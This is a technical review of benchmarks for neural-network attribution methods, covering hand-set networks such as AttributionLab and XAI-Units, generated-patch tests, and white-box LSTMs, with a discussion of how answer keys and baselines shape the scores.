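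Methods that remove parts of the input do not generally score better than those that don't. RISE scores best on the time series, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to its measuring directly what happens when a segment is masked. But KernelSHAP also replaces parts of the input and scores almost zero there, perhaps because it treats each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature. In FunnyBirds, RISE scores higher than integrated gradients on two of the three networks and slightly lower on ResNet-50.

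A method benefits most when it measures the effect of the same kind of change used to make the key. In the table experiment, lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient. The key is therefore nearly the gradient, and the gradient's score of 0.980 mainly confirms that two ways of calculating a slope agree. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP measured a different quantity, contributions relative to zero, so their lower scores are not good evidence that they are less faithful.

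This choice would also determine which method is scored as correct in the earlier one-feature example, where the gradient gave 0 and occlusion gave 1. A key based on a small step would agree with the gradient, and one based on setting the feature to zero would agree with occlusion. A benchmark should therefore specify the change it makes and, where possible, score methods against more than one key.

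### Running each test twice

The synthetic tests in Oh also address whether a poor result comes from the explanation method or the model. Each test first uses the function that generated the data as the model. Nothing has been trained at this stage, so any error must come from the explanation method. The test then runs on a random forest, an XGBoost model and a small neural network, all trained on noisy samples from the same function.

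The main tests measure how well a method identifies which pairs of features interact. For example, in f = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, only x₃ and x₄ interact, because the effect of each depends on the other. If a function has n interacting pairs, the score is the fraction of the method's n highest-ranked pairs that actually interact. Oh compared the new method with k-SII, which extends Shapley values to pairs.

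| Model explained | Oh's method | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

Both methods are almost perfect on the true function, so a benchmark that used only trained models would make them look worse than they are at finding the designed interactions. But Oh notes that the lower scores in the second stage combine the method's error with the model's departures from the true function, including interactions the model added. A method can also have more trouble with the many small steps in a forest's output than with a smooth function.

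The gap between the methods' scores on the same trained model must come from the methods, and Oh attributes most of it to sampling noise in the new method. But a method would also score lower if it correctly reported an interaction the model had added, so the scores alone can't show which method describes the trained models better. Showing that would require measuring the interactions in each trained model directly, with enough samples to make the noise negligible.

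### Generating features from the network

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoid training on designed data. They take a network already trained on ImageNet, keep its weights fixed and start from an image of random noise. They then adjust the pixels of one patch until the network produces the desired output for a chosen class.

To test how attribution methods treat unused features, they add a second patch that activates a different class. While generating it, they penalise any change it causes in the first class's score, both with and without the first patch present. If the penalty falls close to zero, the second patch is a "null feature" for the first class, and an attribution method explaining that class should ignore it. They measure how much attribution this patch receives in 1,000 generated images, where lower is better. Extremal perturbation, which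 searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, scored 0.047, GradCAM 0.135, integrated gradients 0.534 and the plain gradient 0.835.

Another test by Khakzar and colleagues creates the either-cue case in a real input. They generate two patches that are each enough to produce the same output, so removing one makes almost no difference while the other is present. Extremal perturbation tended to highlight only one patch, as expected from a search for the smallest sufficient region. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, did best at attributing the output to both patches. But it also gave a lot of attribution to null features, and they warn that such a method may highlight everything in the image.

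In a later paper, Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues object to both this work and label reassignment because the network may not use the intended features. For this work, the objection is too strong for a patch as a whole, because the generation process checks that adding the patch changes the output, but it holds for individual pixels.

The null feature has a similar weakness. Some of its pixels could raise the class score while others lower it by the same amount, so the patch as a whole would have no effect even though the network uses its pixels. In practice, removing a patch that should make no difference still changed the output by about 7 per cent on average. A small amount of attribution to a null feature can therefore be correct.

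Noise with two generated patches is also very unlike anything in ImageNet. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify what contributes to the output for any input. This is a fair answer if the aim is to find methods that fail, but it is weaker support for a ranking, because a method that does well on generated patches may do worse on photographs.

### What to report for each trained model

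Benchmark makers could use these interventions to describe every model they train before scoring any attributions. At a minimum, a useful report would include the model's behaviour when cues conflict, its accuracy with cues removed one at a time and all together, and how much these results vary across several training runs.

The two-feature example, in which x₁ and x₂ always equal the label, shows how the first two work together. In the table, removing a feature means setting it to 0, and both labels are equally common. All five models have perfect accuracy on ordinary test data. The last model uses a third, unmarked feature that also matches the label in ordinary data but is unrelated to x₁ in the conflict test.

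| What the model uses | Follows x₁ when x₁ and x₂ conflict | Accuracy without x₁ | Accuracy without x₂ | Accuracy without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| x₂ only | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Either is enough for output 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both are necessary for output 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An unmarked third feature | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

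The conflict test identifies the first two models but can't tell the other three apart, so the removals are used to separate those. A report should also include the average change in the model's scores, which can reveal use that doesn't change the predicted label. For the weighted models in the earlier example, the score on a single conflicting input is enough to determine w.

Benchmarks usually provide too little evidence about how much results vary between training runs. Hesse and colleagues trained each network twice and kept the more accurate one. Across three network types, the overall scores of two attribution methods differed by at most 0.039 between runs. But for the vision transformer, the share of predictions that stayed the same with only the highlighted parts left differed by 0.11 to 0.12, while accuracy differed by only 0.01. Hesse and colleagues suggest that models with similar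 accuracy may learn similar functions. Similar attribution scores are weak evidence for this, because a method could get the same score on two networks that rely on different parts.

Two runs are also too few to detect a choice that depends on chance. If training settles on each of two interchangeable cues half the time, two runs will agree half the time, while ten will all agree only about once in 500. When runs disagree, each model needs its own answer key, because an average of the keys would describe none of the models.

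## Networks whose used features are fixed by construction

Interventions on a trained network show only the effects of the changes someone tried. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues avoid this limit by designing the data and setting every network weight by hand. They can therefore calculate the output for any input and work out what each pixel contributes, which is more detail than label reassignment can give.

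### A network that counts colours

AttributionLab's main network must identify the colour that covers the most pixels. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and shows four patches (triangles, squares or circles) on a dark grey background. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the background is (20, 20, 20). Each patch has its own colour, but about half of its pixels, chosen at random, keep the background colour.

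The network consists of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Three of them together test whether a whole number x is greater than i:

above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

This equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Only the number N is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N, so a further unit can recognise it:

is(x, N) = ReLU(above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N)).

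A detector for the colour (R, G, B) combines three of these recognisers:

colour(r, g, b) = ReLU(is(r, R) + is(g, G) + is(b, B) − 2).

When a detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) receives a pixel of exactly that colour, its red recogniser outputs 1, because above(255, 254) = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and above(255, 255) = ReLU(0 − 0) = 0. The green and blue recognisers also output 1, so the detector outputs 3 − 2 = 1. If green rises to 128, a change too small to see, above(128, 126) = ReLU(2 − 1) and above(128, 127) = ReLU(1 − 0) both equal 1. The green recogniser then outputs 0, and the detector outputs 2 − 2 = 0.

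The detectors process each pixel separately and produce one map of 0s and 1s for each target colour. Convolutional layers then add up the values in each map. In the simplest version, every weight is 1 and the filter moves in steps of its own width, so it counts each pixel once. On a 6 by 6 map, a 3 by 3 filter produces four sums, and a 2 by 2 filter adds these together.

Trained networks are unlikely to have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also made a version with several filters whose outputs the next layer recombines. With two filters, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7 at one position and 0.9 and 0.1 at another, so adding the two outputs still counts each pixel once.

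The final layers copy the totals unchanged and are there only to make the network resemble a standard image classifier. A softmax function then turns the totals into probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also imitate how trained networks can respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels switch on wherever a pixel is neither a target colour nor the background grey, and random connections feed these channels into the counting layers. Even one black pixel can therefore change the totals unpredictably.

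### Which pixels count, and how much

By design, adding or removing any foreground pixel changes the output (the sensitivity property), and every such pixel changes it by the same amount (the symmetry property). Each pixel adds exactly 1 to the total for its colour, so the network can't use one corner of a square in place of the whole square. The answer key assigns 1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other patch colours and 0 to the background.

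Symmetry holds for the totals but not for the probabilities. Suppose an image had only 12 red, 10 green and 5 blue pixels. The probability of red would be 0.880. Removing a green pixel would raise it to 0.952, while removing a blue one would raise it by less than 0.001. The key assigns −1 to both pixels, although the green one has about 160 times the effect. For the probability, the key therefore has the right pixels and signs but the wrong magnitudes. For the total of the winning colour, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure occlusion, −1 is wrong because the other patch colours have no effect.

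### Results for attribution methods

Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark at an F1 score of 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference image, the usual default, and passed when the reference had the true background colour. Occlusion also failed when it replaced pixels with black and passed when it replaced them with the background grey.

The difference comes from the network's design. With a grey reference, a background pixel has the same value in the image and the reference, so integrated gradients assigns it zero attribution. With a black reference, the two values differ by 20 in each colour channel, and the line between the two images passes through colours that switch on the extra channels.

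If a network responds erratically to black, painting the background black changes its output. Attribution to the background correctly reflects the effect of that change. It counts as an error only because the benchmark's answer key defines relevance by comparison with grey. Someone explaining a network trained on photographs has no such background colour to choose for this comparison.

LIME first divides the image into segments and gives all pixels in a segment the same score. It failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm. With Quickshift, it passed at the pass mark of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6. With SAM, a large pretrained segmentation model, it passed at both.

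DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the winning colour with those that counted against it. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs and failed when they scored positive or negative pixels separately. They saw a similar mixture of signs on neighbouring, similarly coloured pixels with a network trained on ImageNet. But they used a black reference for DeepSHAP in the colour task, and this wrong baseline may have caused some of its errors.

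GradCAM, extremal perturbation and IBA, which restricts the information passing through a layer, also passed. Zhang and colleagues scored them only on positive pixels and against a blurred key, because these methods produce coarse maps.

A second network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. Black is now the true background, and integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP had nearly perfect precision and recall on almost every image.

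Even this simple network can make a correct attribution look wrong. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the same as for a blank image. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the two outputs among the pixels, with equal shares for interchangeable pixels, so an exact calculation gives each white pixel 0. But removing any one of them changes the output from 0 to 29, and the key marks them all as relevant. Both results are correct because integrated gradients measures the difference from a blank image, while the key reflects the effect of removing a single pixel.

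### Checking tests that have no answer key

Researchers can also use a known network to check tests that work without ground truth. Deletion blacks out pixels in order of attribution and records how quickly the probability of the predicted class falls. Insertion starts from a black image and adds the pixels back. Sensitivity-N repeatedly blacks out N random pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of their attributions.

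Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by each test and by F1 score against the known truth. They report the correlations between these rankings for a network with the simulated response to unfamiliar colours and for one without it. The last two columns show Spearman's rank correlations, calculated with the standard formula from the ranks printed in the paper.

| Test | Reported, with the response | Reported, without it | From printed ranks, with the response | From printed ranks, without it |
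|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both sets of figures rise when the response is absent, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make such tests unreliable. This is plausible, since the tests fill the image with black pixels that the network was not designed to handle. But the figures are poor evidence for it, partly because the reported correlations don't match the ranks.

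The F1 scores also use a different key in each condition, counting only positive pixels in the first and all relevant pixels in the second. Deletion ranks the eight methods in the same order in both, so its correlation can have risen only because the F1 ranking changed. According to an appendix, the second network keeps the extra channels and remains open to the same effect, so it is unclear what differed. With eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

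In the remainder task, the correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00, but the method almost guarantees this agreement. Blacking out 30 white pixels at once leaves the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues altered pixels one at a time and counted how often the output changed. The output changes exactly when the altered pixel is white, and those are the pixels the key marks.

### Two networks with the same answers

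Hand-set networks are older than AttributionLab. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) constructed four LSTMs that solve simple tasks on strings of symbols without error. Two of them decide whether, in a string of the letters a, b, c and d, an a comes somewhere before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c. One network keeps counts of the letters and of completed pairs. The other simulates an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads each letter, and stores only the current state and the latest letter.

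The two networks classify every string identically, but their attributions differ greatly. Hao removed the highest-scoring letter from each string, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
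| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random scores | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result on one network and is barely better than chance on the other. Unlike blacking out pixels, deleting a letter always leaves a valid string, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain these results.

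Knowing how a network was built can explain some of its attributions. Occlusion replaces a letter with a vector of zeros, which represents no letter at all and resets the automaton network to its starting state. In the string *aacb*, occluding the c erases the network's record of both a's and changes the answer. Occlusion correctly measures this effect, but the c plays no part in the answer for any real string.

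In the counting network, occlusion gives both a's in *aacb* a score of zero, because when one is occluded, the other can still pair with the b. Hao expected a good method to highlight both, so constructing the network doesn't settle how to score cues that can replace each other.

Hao also varied a weight that controls how sharply the counting network responds to each letter. Three settings gave counters that differed by less than 0.001, but integrated gradients produced visibly different maps. Hao calls the networks nearly identical, but this is true only for real letters. Integrated gradients also evaluates the networks on mixtures of a blank and a letter, where a sharper network's output rises much earlier, so the maps reflect a real difference between the functions.

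### A formula in place of a network

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) uses a formula instead of a neural network. The input has 50 variables measured at 50 times. At a few chosen times, the formula adds up the squares of a few chosen variables, and no other inputs affect the output. The paper's method, Dynamask, searches for a small set of inputs that preserves the output. It pushes the scores of those inputs towards 1 and the rest towards 0.

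Every method tested had a precision of at least 0.99. Averaged over all cut-offs, Dynamask's recall was 0.58 when few variables mattered and 0.68 when few time steps mattered, while four other methods had recalls between 0.14 and 0.16. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) reports similar tests, in which occlusion again had perfect precision and a recall of 0.13 to 0.16.

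But the other methods can have low recall even when their scores are accurate, because the key marks only which inputs matter, not how much they matter. If three relevant inputs are 3, 1 and 0.5, they contribute 9, 1 and 0.25 to the sum, and integrated gradients with a zero reference gives these values. Scaled so that the largest is 1, they become 1, 0.11 and 0.03, and the recall averaged over all cut-offs is 0.38. A method that gave all three inputs a score of 1 would have perfect recall but wouldn't show that one of them contributes 36 times as much as another.

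### XAI-Units

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of small tests modelled on software unit tests, which check one function at a time. Each of its seven types of tabular dataset comes with a network with hand-set weights that shows one kind of behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, in a second, a feature changes another's weight, and others compute logical rules such as "or". The image and text tests use trained models, so it remains uncertain which features those models use.

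Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the tabular data, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the mean squared difference between the attributions and the key for three of the tests, so lower values are better.

| Method | Cancelling, hand-set | Cancelling, trained | Changing weight, hand-set | Changing weight, trained | "Or", hand-set | "Or", trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
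| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

Most errors are larger on the trained networks, as expected if these only approximate the rule in the key. The cancelling test is an exception. On the hand-set network, cancellation makes the gradients zero, so the gradient-based methods score both features zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some of the gradient remains.

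Whether zero is an error depends on the key. Suppose a feature x adds 2 to the output and a second feature c cancels it, so the output is 0. The contributions depend on the order in which one removes the two features:

| Order of removal | Contribution of x | Contribution of c |
|---|---|---|
| c first, then x | 2 | −2 |
| x first, then c | 0 | 0 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 1 | −1 |

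Lee and colleagues remove c first in the cancelling test, so zeros are wrong. In the changing-weight test they remove x first. If they had also removed x first in the cancelling test, the zeros would have been exactly right. Their choice of order also explains why Shapley value sampling, which averages over orders, can't score perfectly on either hand-set network.

The collection is most convincing when it exposes a software fault. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they cannot affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign these features zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had a mean error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained network the error was only 0.002, so a benchmark that used only trained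 networks would not have revealed the fault.

### Cutting connections in a trained network

One can also keep the trained weights and fix only which parts of the image can affect each output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid. They pass each photograph separately through the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet, then give each position its own classifier. The output for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong.

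The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, for instance two dogs. When Rao and colleagues used GradCAM to explain the top-left output, it highlighted both corners. GradCAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so it can't separate two places where the same map is active. In an ordinary network, both dogs could affect the score for "dog", so highlighting both might be correct.

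Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Random noise confined to the top-left photograph would also score perfectly. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't judge attributions within the connected photograph, because nobody knows which of its pixels the trained network uses.

### What failing and passing establish

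Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models if its score reaches a chosen threshold on every model in the class. A single failure therefore shows that a method isn't faithful for the class, but a pass on one network doesn't rule out failures on others. LIME, for example, passed with the help of SAM, but patches of a single colour on plain grey are unusually easy to segment.

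The standard is also stricter than most users need. A doctor wants to know whether a method works on networks trained on medical scans, not on every possible network. A failure on a network with hand-set weights matters to that doctor only if trained networks share the property that caused it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their networks are realistic because they have a conventional structure and a reasonable size. The network for the remainder task has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small standard image classifier. But networks of the same size can compute in very different ways, as Hao's two LSTMs did even though they gave the same answers.

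The colour detector recognises one of about 16.8 million colours and responds only to colours within one step of it. Along the straight line from the background grey to the orange (255, 127, 0), red changes by 235, green by 107 and blue by 20. The detector outputs zero until the last 1/362 of that line, and its whole response occurs there. A program that estimates integrated gradients from 50 evenly spaced points would sample this stretch at most once. A trained network would probably respond more gradually, so a poor result here could be due to this detector's unusually abrupt response.

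The layers that GradCAM uses are also unusual. In the colour network they contain pixel counts for blocks of the image, whereas the late layers of a trained classifier respond to shapes and parts of objects. Domeniconi and colleagues instead tested coarse maps like GradCAM's on trained networks, and made some of their shapes very small to challenge these maps.

In *XAI-Units*, attribution methods can rank differently on the hand-set and trained versions of a network. Gradient × input has by far the largest error of the five methods on the hand-set "or" network, but on the trained network its error is less than half of KernelSHAP's. In the cancelling test, Shapley value sampling performs clearly better than integrated gradients on the hand-set network and slightly worse on the trained one. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-set networks may not carry over to real ones, and they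 don't offer their benchmark as a definitive ranking.
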